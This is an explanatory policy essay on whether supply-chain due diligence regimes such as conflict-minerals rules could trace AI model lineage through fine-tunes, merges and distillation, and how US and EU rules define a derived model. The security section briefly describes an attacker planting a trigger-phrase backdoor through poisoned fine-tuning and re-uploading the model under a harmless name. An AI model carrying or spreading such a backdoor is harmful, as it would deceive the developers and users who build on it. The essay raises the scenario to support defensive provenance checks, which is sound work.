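# Can supply-chain due diligence regimes work for tracing the lineage of AI models?

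## Model lineage and supply-chain due diligence: the basics

Model lineage is the record of which earlier models went into an AI model, and by what steps. Many developers start with an existing model and train it further, combine it with others, shrink it, or teach a new model to imitate it. Someone else may then change the result again. Supply-chain due diligence comes from the trade in physical goods. It requires a company to investigate its suppliers and act on what it finds, and regulators judge the company by its effort as well as the outcome. Governments have made rules of this general kind for conflict minerals, rough diamonds and timber. Whether similar rules could let a buyer or regulator find out which model came from which depends first on how models descend from one another.

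### How one model becomes another

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a little code to run them. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network acts on another, and training adjusts them all a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), stresses that a model's knowledge is spread across all of these weights. So nobody can open the file and point to the part that came from another model.

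Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a narrower body of text. Often the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, which works only with its base model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most models that generate text or images now rely on adapters.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. It needs no training data and very little skill. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that people do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and that merges make up about 30% of the models on a well-known public leaderboard for open language models.

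Pruning and quantization make a model smaller. Pruning deletes weights, or whole layers of them, that contribute little. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, for example in four bits instead of sixteen. In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers to questions and trains a "student" model on those answers, without copying any weights. Companies dispute whether the student counts as a descendant of the teacher.

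An invented case shows how these steps pile up. A company publishes Alder, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. Alder has 30 billion of them and, at two bytes each, fills 60 gigabytes. Its licence allows changes and resale as long as the seller names Alder. Four other parties then go to work:

1. A medical start-up fine-tunes Alder on clinical text and uploads the result as Birch.
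2. A hobbyist averages Birch with Maple, a stranger's fine-tune of Alder for customer service, and uploads Cedar.
3. A hosting firm cuts a fifth of Cedar's layers and quantizes the rest to four bits. The new model, Dogwood, takes up about 12 gigabytes and runs on a single gaming card.
4. A software vendor collects Dogwood's answers to two million patient questions and trains a small model, Elm, on them, starting from random weights. Hospitals rent Elm over the internet as an appointment assistant.

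The table follows one single weight down this chain, with made-up values.

| Model | Step | The weight |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Base model | 0.4127 |
| Birch | Fine-tuned from Alder | 0.4131 |
| Cedar | Average of Birch and Maple (0.4119) | 0.4125 |
| Dogwood | Pruned and quantized from Cedar | 0.4 |
| Elm | Distilled from Dogwood | No counterpart |

The hospital knows the vendor, and the vendor knows that it used Dogwood, but they may know little beyond that. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see past its own contract partners. The horizon can be even closer when models are free to download. The hosting firm never signed anything with the hobbyist, so it has no supplier in the ordinary sense to contact.

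Actual family trees are larger than this one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. In one modest tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations, and only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. Laufer and colleagues drew the links from tags on each model's page, which name the parent and the kind of step, so the tree contains only what people documented. A third of the models had no descriptive page text.

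When a developer conceals a model's parent, the model looks the same on paper as one that has no parent. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study that predicts a model's performance from its relatives, sorts models into fine-tuned, merged and "other". The "other" category includes both true base models and models with incomplete or missing lineage information.

Some undeclared parent models have been discovered by chance. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming software, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a user routed the program's traffic through a proxy on their own machine and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the link within hours, and a co-founder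 called the omission a mistake.

The same month, the Japanese company Rakuten presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model. Within hours, developers found the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in its configuration file. Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国'套壳'现象凸显* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes this case and a later one from Saudi Arabia. In September, the state-backed firm Humain introduced a "100% Saudi" model with 428 billion weights in total and 23 billion active, the same numbers as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. Readers noticed, and the person who had announced the model then said that it built on MiniMax M3. Humain said it had trained the model further on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic material, according to *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026).

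In each case, a leftover name or a matching number revealed the base model. But names are easy to change, and Cursor's previous model had blocked the kind of interception that exposed Composer 2's base.

### Who wants to know, and why

Security teams want lineage because flaws are copied along with a model's weights. An attacker can take a popular model, fine-tune it on poisoned data to add a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and upload it again under a harmless name. If someone had done this to Birch, Cedar and Dogwood might carry the backdoor too, and the hosting firm would have no reason to look for it. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants developers to document the origin of every model they fine-tune or distil from, as well as the models those were built from.

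Licence holders have a simpler interest in lineage, which is getting credit. Alder's maker wants its name on Elm, or at least on Dogwood. Laufer and colleagues found that licences change between models and their descendants. Models under Meta's restrictive Llama 3 licence tend to be upstream of models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which sometimes departs from the parent's terms. Someone who reads only the last model's licence may believe they have a permission that nobody upstream gave.

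Tracing lineage matters more when governments ban particular developers. Suppose the hospital's government forbids public bodies to use models from Alder's maker. A ban that covers only products under the maker's own name is easy to obey but may achieve little. Extending it to descendants of those products would require some way to find them. The extended ban could cover many models. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua report on Guangming Online, gives Chinese models' share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year as 41%.

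Finally, regulators may want the duties attached to a model to carry over when others modify or deploy it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) draws on food law to suggest that regulators might require anyone who modifies a model to keep records of the original and the changes, so that an investigator could trace a serious incident back to the underlying model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that businesses that buy AI keep similar records for every model they deploy, in the form of an AI bill of materials that lists the system's components and includes the model's fine-tuning history and modification records. It links this proposal to the duties that the EU AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models.

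### Three kinds of regime

The trade in physical goods offers three designs to copy, and they differ in what counts as a breach.

Under *disclosure after inquiry*, a company must ask where its inputs came from and publish the answer. The template is Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to IMPACT, a non-profit that has run mineral traceability work in the Democratic Republic of Congo, companies had to state whether they were sourcing gold, tin, tantalum or tungsten from Congo or its neighbours. A company commits an offence by failing to inquire or report, not by buying the mineral. Elm's vendor would ask the hosting firm about Dogwood, ask again if the reply lacked detail, and publish the result even if it learned nothing.

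*Government certification* means that a state vouches for the goods. Since 2003, the Kimberley Process has required each parcel of rough diamonds to have a certificate at export, in which the issuing government attests that the stones are conflict-free. A parcel without a certificate cannot lawfully enter another member country. For models, some authority would have to examine Alder or Birch and issue a certificate, and buyers would refuse files that lacked one.

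The third design is a *ban on illegal goods with a duty of care*. The main example is timber. The United States has applied its Lacey Act to illegally logged wood since 2008, and the European Union followed with a timber regulation in 2013. This kind of law forbids the trade and also holds traders to a standard of reasonable care in checking where the wood came from. Elm's vendor would break such a law by selling a descendant of a prohibited model, and its liability would depend partly on how carefully it had checked the model's lineage.

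All three leave a company with the practical problem of how to look. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, wrote the standard procedure for minerals. The third edition, from the OECD (2016), covers all minerals from conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world. It is a recommendation and not a law. OECD members and nine other governments have agreed to promote it to companies that operate in or from their territories. It has five steps:

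1. **Set up management systems.** The company adopts a policy, trains staff, collects data on its supply chain and opens a channel for complaints.
2. **Identify and assess risks.** It reviews that data for red flags, and where it finds one it maps the actual circumstances of the supplier or mine.
3. **Respond to the risks.** Staff report the findings to senior management, which decides whether to keep trading while the supplier improves, to suspend trade or to leave.
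4. **Have an independent party audit** the due diligence at chosen points in the chain, in practice the smelters and refiners.
5. **Report publicly** every year.

The second step would matter most for Elm's vendor. A model page that names no parent is an obvious red flag, though a very common one according to the figures above.

In 2026 the OECD issued separate guidance for companies that develop or use AI. Its six steps keep the policy, risk assessment, response and public reporting from the minerals guidance, replace the audit with tracking of results, and add remedy for people who suffer harm. The steps cover adverse impacts in general and do not single out lineage. As in the minerals guidance, companies are advised to concentrate on "control points", stages where a few firms deal with very many others. The AI guidance suggests that some makers of foundation models (large general-purpose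 models that others build on) may be control points.

### Weighing ore and copying files

An inquiry into a good's origin needs a record to follow, such as a chain of custody, which documents everyone who held or changed the good on its way to the buyer. ISO's international standard *Chain of custody* (2020) defines several ways to keep one. In the *identity preserved* model, goods come from a single source and stay apart from all others, so a buyer can trace a bag of coffee to one farm. In the *segregated* model, goods from several approved sources may mix with each other but never with unapproved goods. The *mass balance* model lets approved and unapproved goods mix freely and controls only the quantities. A roaster that buys 10 tonnes of certified beans and 20 tonnes of ordinary ones may sell 10 tonnes as certified (leaving aside losses in roasting), even though a bag sold as certified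 might contain no certified beans.

ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a reference document for sustainability schemes, notes that a product can move from a stricter chain-of-custody model to a looser one but never back, because nobody can restore the link between goods and their origin once it is lost. OECD's *Enhancing Resilience Through Traceability*, a study of lithium and nickel, concludes that end-to-end tracing is often neither feasible nor desirable, and that mass balance with credible audits is usually enough for purposes such as stockpiling.

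Two of these models apply to AI fairly easily. Birch has one parent, so it could be tracked as identity preserved. A segregated rule could admit Cedar if both Birch and Maple were on an approved list. Mass balance has no obvious equivalent, because no accepted unit measures how much of one model another contains. Cursor offered one when it said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. That figure describes Cursor's effort fairly but measures descent poorly, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights however long it continues. Another difficulty is that the ISO standard excludes services as final outputs, and a hospital that reaches Elm only over the internet is buying a service.

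Quantities are a deeper problem. All six variants of these models that ISEAL compares include a check that a company sells no more certified volume than it bought, after allowing for processing losses. (In pure certificate trading the check applies to credits.) If a smelter buys *Q* tonnes of approved ore and recovers a fraction *r* of it as metal, it can honestly sell at most *r* × *Q* tonnes of approved metal. An inspector who finds more than that in the sales ledger knows that some came from elsewhere, without having to identify individual ingots. The check works because ore, stones and logs are used up, so a tonne sold to one buyer is not available to the next.

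This check does not work for weights, because copying Alder costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A company can lawfully build one product or ten thousand from one download, so there is no *Q*, and no surplus for an inspector to find. A seller could attach the papers of a single approved model to any number of unrelated files, and every ledger would still balance.

Mineral supply chains are narrowest in the middle, at the smelters and refiners, which is why the OECD directs so much of the checking there. Model families are also narrow at one point, but it comes at the start, where a handful of companies train the large base models. After that, almost anyone can take part. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that users were adding more than 100,000 models a month to Hugging Face in early 2025. Alder's maker is easy to find and inspect, but that inspection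 would not reveal that Cedar exists, and the hobbyist who made Cedar is much harder to find.

Model files are easier to trace than minerals in one respect. According to IMPACT, gold refined in the United Arab Emirates and diamonds cut in India often lose their proof of origin once a processor combines them with material from other sources. Copies of a model are exact, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, for example from 0.4127 to 0.4131. Anyone who holds both files may therefore still be able to trace Dogwood's weights to Alder, even though Dogwood's have been rounded. Elm shares no weights with its teacher, Dogwood, so any trace of Dogwood would have to appear in Elm's answers.

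## What counts as a derived model in law

Before anyone looks for traces of Dogwood in Elm's answers, someone has to decide what counts as descent. Elm's vendor copied none of Dogwood's weights, but Elm learned from Dogwood's answers. A hospital that equates descent with copying weights would call Elm a new model, while one that also counts learning from another model's answers would call it a descendant. Legislators in Washington, officials in Brussels and the networking company Cisco all define descent differently.

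Five cases bring out the differences. In each, a banned developer has published an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), and somebody else makes a model that owes something to it:

1. A start-up fine-tunes the banned model on 10 billion tokens of its own text.
2. A hobbyist averages the banned model with another one, giving it a share of 10%.
3. A vendor collects the banned model's answers and trains a new model on them, starting from random weights.
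4. A laboratory trains a new model on text from the web, some of which the banned model wrote.
5. An engineer copies the banned model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, and trains fresh weights.

### A ban by developer

The main American rule in force, Section 1532 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, binds the Defense Department and its contractors. It defines the banned products by who made them. The ban covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek developed. It also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of.

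Only the word "successor" concerns lineage, and Congress did not define it. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the word's breadth could raise complex questions. The most natural reading is that a successor must also come from DeepSeek or its affiliates, so the ban covers DeepSeek's next model but not the start-up's fine-tune. But a contractor who runs that fine-tune is running 70 billion of DeepSeek's weights, almost unchanged, and a prosecutor could argue that this is using DeepSeek's AI. Both readings seem defensible. Congress used similar wording for the intelligence agencies, whose guidelines must require the removal of DeepSeek "or its successors", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

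Other Chinese developers come under a weaker provision. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to "consider issuing" guidance against AI from any "covered artificial intelligence company" that the Secretary judges to be a security risk. A company is covered if it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, if one of those countries has unmitigated control or influence over it, or if it appears on certain government lists, including the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Contractors must stop using a covered company's AI only if the Secretary issues the guidance.

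On 8 June 2026 the department added Alibaba, which makes the popular Qwen models, and Baidu to the 1260H list. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, tell contractors that Section 1532 prohibits AI from listed companies outright. That overstates the enacted text, under which a listing makes a company eligible for exclusion and nothing more. Even the gain in eligibility was probably small, since companies run from China were likely covered already. (Both groups have parent companies in the Cayman Islands, so the listing does at least end any argument about domicile.)

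The listing may matter more through Section 805 of the fiscal 2024 defence act. Since 30 June 2026, that section has barred the department from buying directly from listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it will also bar the department from buying goods or services that include those of listed companies. A fine-tune of Qwen could well "include" an Alibaba product. Kobes and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether the regulations will extend to subcomponents, which could determine whether the ban covers a model derived from a derivative of Qwen.

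### Naming the derivative model

Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, would explicitly cover fine-tuned models. It would extend the flat ban to ten more Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and to any "derivative model" of the listed developers' AI. A model is derivative if its "weights, parameters, or training outputs" come "in whole or in material part" from another model. The bill's examples are fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, merging and "any other adaptation technique". The Secretary would also have to issue the guidance on covered companies, and the contractor ban would follow 90 days later.

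The bill does not specify how many generations the label covers. Birch, a direct fine-tune of Alder, would clearly qualify if Alder's maker were on the list. A court would probably also call Dogwood a derivative, though it is three steps away, because nearly all of its weights trace back to Alder's, but the definition has no clause for chains of derivation. Elm is harder to classify because it descends from Alder only through Dogwood's answers.

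Under the same section, anyone who provides a derivative of a covered company's model would itself become a covered company too. If the Secretary then found a security risk, the Secretary could exclude that firm's other AI, including models it had trained from scratch. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, would be covered because it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. This seems a heavy consequence for one fine-tune, and the easiest way for a firm to avoid it would be to leave the parent model undocumented.

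Section 1651 is a proposal, and its definition binds nobody unless an enacted text contains it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its own defence bill, while the Senate's text was still the committee's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the negotiated version. It renumbers many sections (one on a scientific advisory group moved from 213 to 223), so readers cannot use the number 1651 to check whether the definition survived.

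A second proposal, the China FIREWALL Act, would reach beyond defence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) says the bill would require federal agencies to remove AI models made by "foreign entities of concern" and bar them from acquiring software that relies on such models. That rule would cover products that contain no derived model. For example, a vendor whose billing program sends queries to an unmodified Kimi model could lose its federal customers. But the rule might not cover Elm, because Elm needs nothing from Dogwood after training.

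### A third of the original computing

The EU AI Act places documentation duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. This threshold is indicative, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

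A standard approximation puts the computing for a training run at six operations per parameter per token. For the start-up's fine-tune, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (10 × 10⁹ tokens) = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations

If the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the fine-tune used 0.14% of that. The threshold would be 10²⁴ operations, which the start-up would reach only by training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 240 times as many as it used. When the model keeps its size, the parameter count cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed substitute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, about eight times what the start-up used.

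Humain's further training on more than a trillion tokens would pass the one-third threshold only if MiniMax had trained M3 on roughly three trillion tokens or fewer. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion in 2024. If only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, as Cursor said, then Cursor used three times as much computing as Moonshot AI had used to train that base model, or nine times the threshold.

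The Commission's threshold, however, allocates duties and was never meant to determine whether one model derives from another. Using it in a ban would produce odd results. If a model counted as new once the modifier had passed one third, the ban would exempt Composer 2 but cover the start-up's fine-tune. It would also reward companies for doing more training on a banned base model.

### Descent through weights

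Cisco wrote its Model Provenance Constitution, a non-binding reference definition, to accompany a tool for comparing models. Under this definition, two models are related only if a causal chain of "weight derivation" connects them. A link can be training that starts from another model's saved weights, distillation from a teacher model, a mechanical change (such as quantization, pruning or merging), or an exact copy. Any sequence of these also counts. Dogwood and Elm are therefore both descendants of Alder.

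The definition also lists eight resemblances that do not count as descent, including a shared architecture, vocabulary or training objective. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 are therefore unrelated under this definition, even though they share a developer and a name, because neither started from the other's weights. Section 1532 leads to the opposite result for two DeepSeek models of different sizes because they have the same developer.

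A definition based on weights does not easily cover distillation. Cisco includes it as "indirect descent" and accepts three kinds of evidence for a link: documentation from the releasing organisation, a comparison of the saved weights, or an authoritative outside analysis. Unless a researcher had studied Elm, its link to Dogwood would depend on the vendor's own documentation.

Under this standard, names and matching architectures are not enough to prove descent either. The DeepSeek name in Rakuten's configuration file and the matching sizes of Humain's model and M3 were good reasons to investigate, but neither would have been proof. The later admission that Humain's model was built on M3 might have been proof, if it counted as official documentation.

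### The five cases compared

| Case | Section 1532 | Section 1651 (proposed) | China FIREWALL Act (proposed) | Does the maker become a provider by modification under the EU guideline? | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune | Disputed | Covered | Probably covered | No, at 0.14% | Related |
| Merge with a 10% share | Disputed | Depends on "material part" | Unclear | No, almost no training | Related |
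| Distilled model | Probably not covered | Covered if "material" | Probably not covered | No, it is a new model | Related |
| Web text with some outputs | Not covered | Depends on "material part" | Probably not covered | No, it is a new model | Probably unrelated |
| Copied architecture, fresh weights | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | No, it is a new model | Unrelated |

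The makers of the last three models could still have duties in Europe as providers of new models if those models were large and general enough.

Laws everywhere treat only copied architecture in much the same way. Among the American texts, Section 1651 has the widest reach and also depends most on a single undefined phrase.

The merge seems the easiest case to measure, because the hobbyist chose Birch's 10% share. Suppose Birch's maker is the banned developer. The single weight followed earlier was 0.4119 in Maple and 0.4131 in Birch. Merging nine parts Maple with one part Birch gives 0.4120, so Birch has moved that weight by about 0.0001. It has moved nearly every other weight in the model by similarly small amounts.

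If the banned developer is Alder's maker, the 10% is irrelevant, because Birch and Maple are both fine-tunes of Alder and the merge is essentially all Alder whatever proportions the hobbyist picks. This is common, since averaging usually works only between models with a shared ancestor. An investigator would have to trace each ingredient back to its base before relying on the declared proportions.

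Cisco does not fully settle the question of the web text. It lists training on synthetic data (text that models generate) among the open questions for a later revision. Until then, it classifies ambiguous pairs as independent.

### How much is a material part?

CTB with Zhou Zhou paraphrase Section 1651 as covering models "substantially derived" from restricted ones. The bill's actual wording is "material part", which could change which models it covers. "Substantial" suggests a large amount, while "material", in much of American law, describes something that could affect a decision. Under the False Claims Act, which the government uses against contractors who certify falsely, a fact is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment. By analogy, even a 10% share would be material if the department would have refused to buy the product after learning of it. But this test would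 be circular, because the definition is supposed to settle whether the department should refuse.

Reading either word as a quantity requires a choice of what to measure, and the obvious candidates conflict:

- **Copied weights.** The fine-tune scores close to 100%, and Elm, the distilled model, scores zero.
- **Computing.** The base accounts for nearly all of the light fine-tune but only a quarter of Composer 2.
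- **Training data.** Elm's training text comes entirely from its teacher. If its two million answers average 500 tokens, that is a billion tokens. A laboratory that trains on 10 trillion tokens from the web, of which one in a thousand came from the same teacher, takes in 10 billion. By volume the accidental borrower has taken ten times as much as the deliberate one, while by share it has taken a thousandth.

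Trade law offers two more precedents, but neither transfers well to AI models. American customs officials assign a product to the country where a manufacturer last "substantially transformed" it into an article with a new name, character or use. A start-up that turned a general model into a medical one and renamed it could fairly claim to have done this, so a ban that relied on this test would constrain almost nobody. Export control officials often disregard foreign-made goods if American content makes up less than 10% or 25% of their value. An open-weight model is free to download, so its share of a product's value might be counted as zero.

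The remaining approach is to judge a part by its effects and treat it as material if it brings the trait of concern with it, such as a backdoor or a political slant. This is closest to the purpose of the ban, but it requires a separate test for every trait, and a tester cannot find a backdoor without some idea of what triggers it.

Whoever drafts the final rule could at least delegate the choice. In Section 1650 of the same bill, on the sources behind AI-generated text, the U.S. Senate committee told a Pentagon official to set "thresholds for materiality". Section 1651 has no such instruction.

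### A wide or a narrow line

The argument for a wide definition is that a narrow one is very cheap to escape. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, compares them with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairmen argue that a radio stays on its mast, whereas someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The calculation above supports their argument. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the light fine-tune in about 2,900 hours, which costs less than $10,000 at $3 an hour. If that were enough to change a model's legal origin, a ban on a developer's models would stop only companies that didn't fine-tune them first.

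Cisco argues for a narrow definition of descent. If architecture or similar behaviour counted, licence claims would extend to whole families of unrelated models, and audits would produce many false alarms. When the evidence is unclear, Cisco would rather miss a link than assert a false one, because a wrong accusation does immediate harm, while later reviews can catch a missed link. That is sensible for a licence dispute between two companies, but less convincing for a military buyer, who may have no later review and could be harmed more by one hidden backdoor than by wrongly rejecting many products.

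A broad definition also burdens honest sellers. CTB with Zhou Zhou expect procurement rules to deter suppliers from using Chinese models even where the law allows them. Section 1651 would require a seller to consider every model whose answers might have entered its training data, which nobody can do for web text. Most large models trained on recent web pages have probably been trained on some text from DeepSeek, Qwen and their American rivals. If any amount of such text counted, nearly every new model would be a derivative of nearly every popular one, and the label would no longer help buyers choose between models.

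The strongest case is for counting a model as derived if it contains weights copied from another, in any proportion and through any number of generations. That rule covers fine-tunes and merges without requiring a definition of "material", and an inspector with both models' files can often check it. Deliberate distillation probably belongs in the definition too, an assumption behind other bills in Congress that target it directly, but the rule there should depend on whether the developer set out to collect another model's answers. Developers keep records of such projects, and a supplier can be asked for them. Model answers that a developer collects incidentally in web text should not count. A narrow definition has drawbacks, as the Kimberley Process found with its restricted definition of a conflict diamond, and a developer could exploit this one by publishing a teacher model's answers on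 the web and then collecting them as ordinary web text.

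## Conflict minerals: asking suppliers and publishing the answer

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act has produced more than a decade of evidence on what companies learn when they ask suppliers where their materials came from. The US Congress passed it in July 2010 to reduce the money that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo made from mines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies made their first filings in 2014.

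### From the first question to the filing

The rule covers tin, tantalum and tungsten, known together as the 3T minerals, and gold. Tin is in solder and tantalum is in the capacitors of phones and laptops. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of 18 reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure:

1. **Check the products.** The rule applies to companies that report to the SEC, including foreign ones, if they make a product or contract for its manufacture and the product needs one of the four minerals. A shop that only resells other firms' phones has nothing to file.
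2. **Ask about the country of origin.** The company makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into whether the minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The SEC prescribes no method but expects a reasonable design and good faith.
3. **Investigate further.** If the company has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the region, and may not be scrap, it must trace their source and chain of custody and find out whether armed groups benefited. Nearly all companies use the OECD's five steps for this.
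4. **File and publish.** Every company files a short form. Those that reached the third step add a report on their efforts and, where they know them, the smelters and countries involved.
5. **Hire an auditor.** The original rule required an independent audit of many of these reports.

The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence to fit a recognised framework and did what it described. The audit doesn't cover whether the minerals financed a militia, so a company that learned nothing can pass. An equivalent audit of Elm's vendor would confirm that the vendor had written to the hosting firm about Dogwood, but might never mention Alder.

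### A court ruling and a retreat

The rule originally required companies to name any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that this compelled statement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but it left most of the rule standing.

SEC staff then told companies that they could leave out the labels, and that they needed an audit only if they called a product conflict-free. This gave companies a reason not to make that claim, since they would have to pay for an audit. None of the 100 filings from 2023 that GAO sampled used the conflict-free label. Seven of the 1,017 companies that filed that year submitted an audit.

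In April 2017, the SEC staff went further and announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that reported only their country-of-origin inquiry and left out the due diligence. This guidance doesn't bind the commissioners, who could still bring a case, but some people in the industry told GAO that companies read it as a promise of no penalties. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. SEC officials suggest this may be due to mergers and companies going private, while industry sources also mention the low risk of punishment.

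The rule was still only half enforced in 2026. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026*, a law firm's notice to clients, says that the relief for due diligence remains in effect but that companies must still inquire in good faith and publish the result. Many do, including Gorman-Rupp, an Ohio pump maker, which filed for 2025. Industry sources told GAO that companies keep reporting partly because they fear losing customers, which would explain why filings fell by only about a quarter.

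### What companies learned by asking

Most companies that investigated could not find out where their minerals came from. The table combines figures from the 2024 report with earlier ones from GAO (2016) and *Conflict Minerals*, GAO's report on the 2022 filings. The percentages are estimates from samples, and those for 2023 have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, so the rise from 2022 to 2023 may be only sampling error.

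| Filing year | Companies that filed | Could not tell after the first inquiry | Could not tell after due diligence (share of those that did it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 42% | 67% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 41% | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 33% | 62% |

In all three years, the share of companies that could not determine where their minerals came from was higher after due diligence than after the first inquiry. This is probably because a company can report after the first inquiry that its minerals "may" have come from the region, while due diligence is meant to identify the actual source. No company in the 2023 sample that conducted due diligence could rule the region out.

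Companies knew even less about whether their minerals had financed armed groups, the question that mattered most to Congress. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence could not say. By 2023, about 15% could, and all of them said no. Between 2021 and 2023, the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo. It found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55% of the gold sites and 35% of the 3T sites. Some of that ore presumably ended up in products covered by the rule, but no company in GAO's sample reported buying any.

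Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, examined the first year's filings, from more than 1,300 companies, to find what predicted failure. Almost 80% could not determine their materials' country of origin, and 1% could declare themselves conflict-free with certainty. Firms were less likely to make that declaration if they operated in more countries or had larger and more dispersed supply chains. So the companies with the most money and influence were often the least able to trace their materials.

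The supplier surveys help explain this. An estimated 95% of the 2023 filers surveyed their suppliers, but a large company can have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Of the companies that sent surveys, 42% reported that some suppliers did not reply. About the same share of all filers complained of incomplete or wrong answers. Some distributors refused to take part because they had not made the goods. The hobbyist who made Cedar would have just as little reason to answer a survey from Elm's vendor.

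These inquiries were expensive. In 2012 the SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. It assumed the rule would affect about 6,000 companies, more than four times as many as ever filed, so its estimate of the total was probably too high.

### Why smelters do most of the work

A phone maker would struggle to trace a capacitor back to a mine one supplier at a time, so most companies try to identify the smelter instead. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) explains that melting and refining destroy the mineral and chemical features that could reveal where ore came from. Someone therefore has to record any information buyers want about the mine before the ore is smelted. There are also few smelters compared with mines or electronics firms, which makes them a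 bottleneck in the supply chain.

Most buyers send their suppliers a standard spreadsheet, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. Each supplier passes the request on until somebody can name the smelters. The names go back up the chain to the buyer, who compares them with a list from the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. Independent assessors visit each smelter that applies for the list and examine how it manages and sources its ore. In 2023, 79% of filers used data from an audit programme of this kind.

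The method works better for judging smelters than for tracing products. Suppliers often list every smelter behind everything they sell, including smelters whose metal may not be in the buyer's product. In Baik and colleagues' data for 2014 to 2018, companies that named their smelters listed 170 on average, more than half of the 301 in the dataset. A buyer can learn very little from such a long list about the source of the metal in one capacitor. Smelters also treat their sources as trade secrets, so some audit programmes publish only a risk category, or one combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover.

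Still, the audits seem to have changed what companies bought. Among companies that gave figures, the average share of their smelters that were certified rose from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018. Part of this rise could have come from smelters getting certified without any companies changing suppliers. Baik and colleagues therefore compared how many companies listed each smelter before and after it was certified, allowing for changes in the smelter's country, and found that about 23 more companies listed it afterward. This is fairly good evidence that certification attracted buyers, although a listing doesn't show how much metal a company bought. Fewer than half of the companies named their smelters, and those that did may have been more careful than the rest.

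Publicity appears to have helped. Companies whose filings were downloaded more often went on to use a larger share of certified smelters. An extra 100 downloads was associated with a rise of 1.2 percentage points. The effect is small, and pressure from campaigners may explain both the downloads and the change in smelters.

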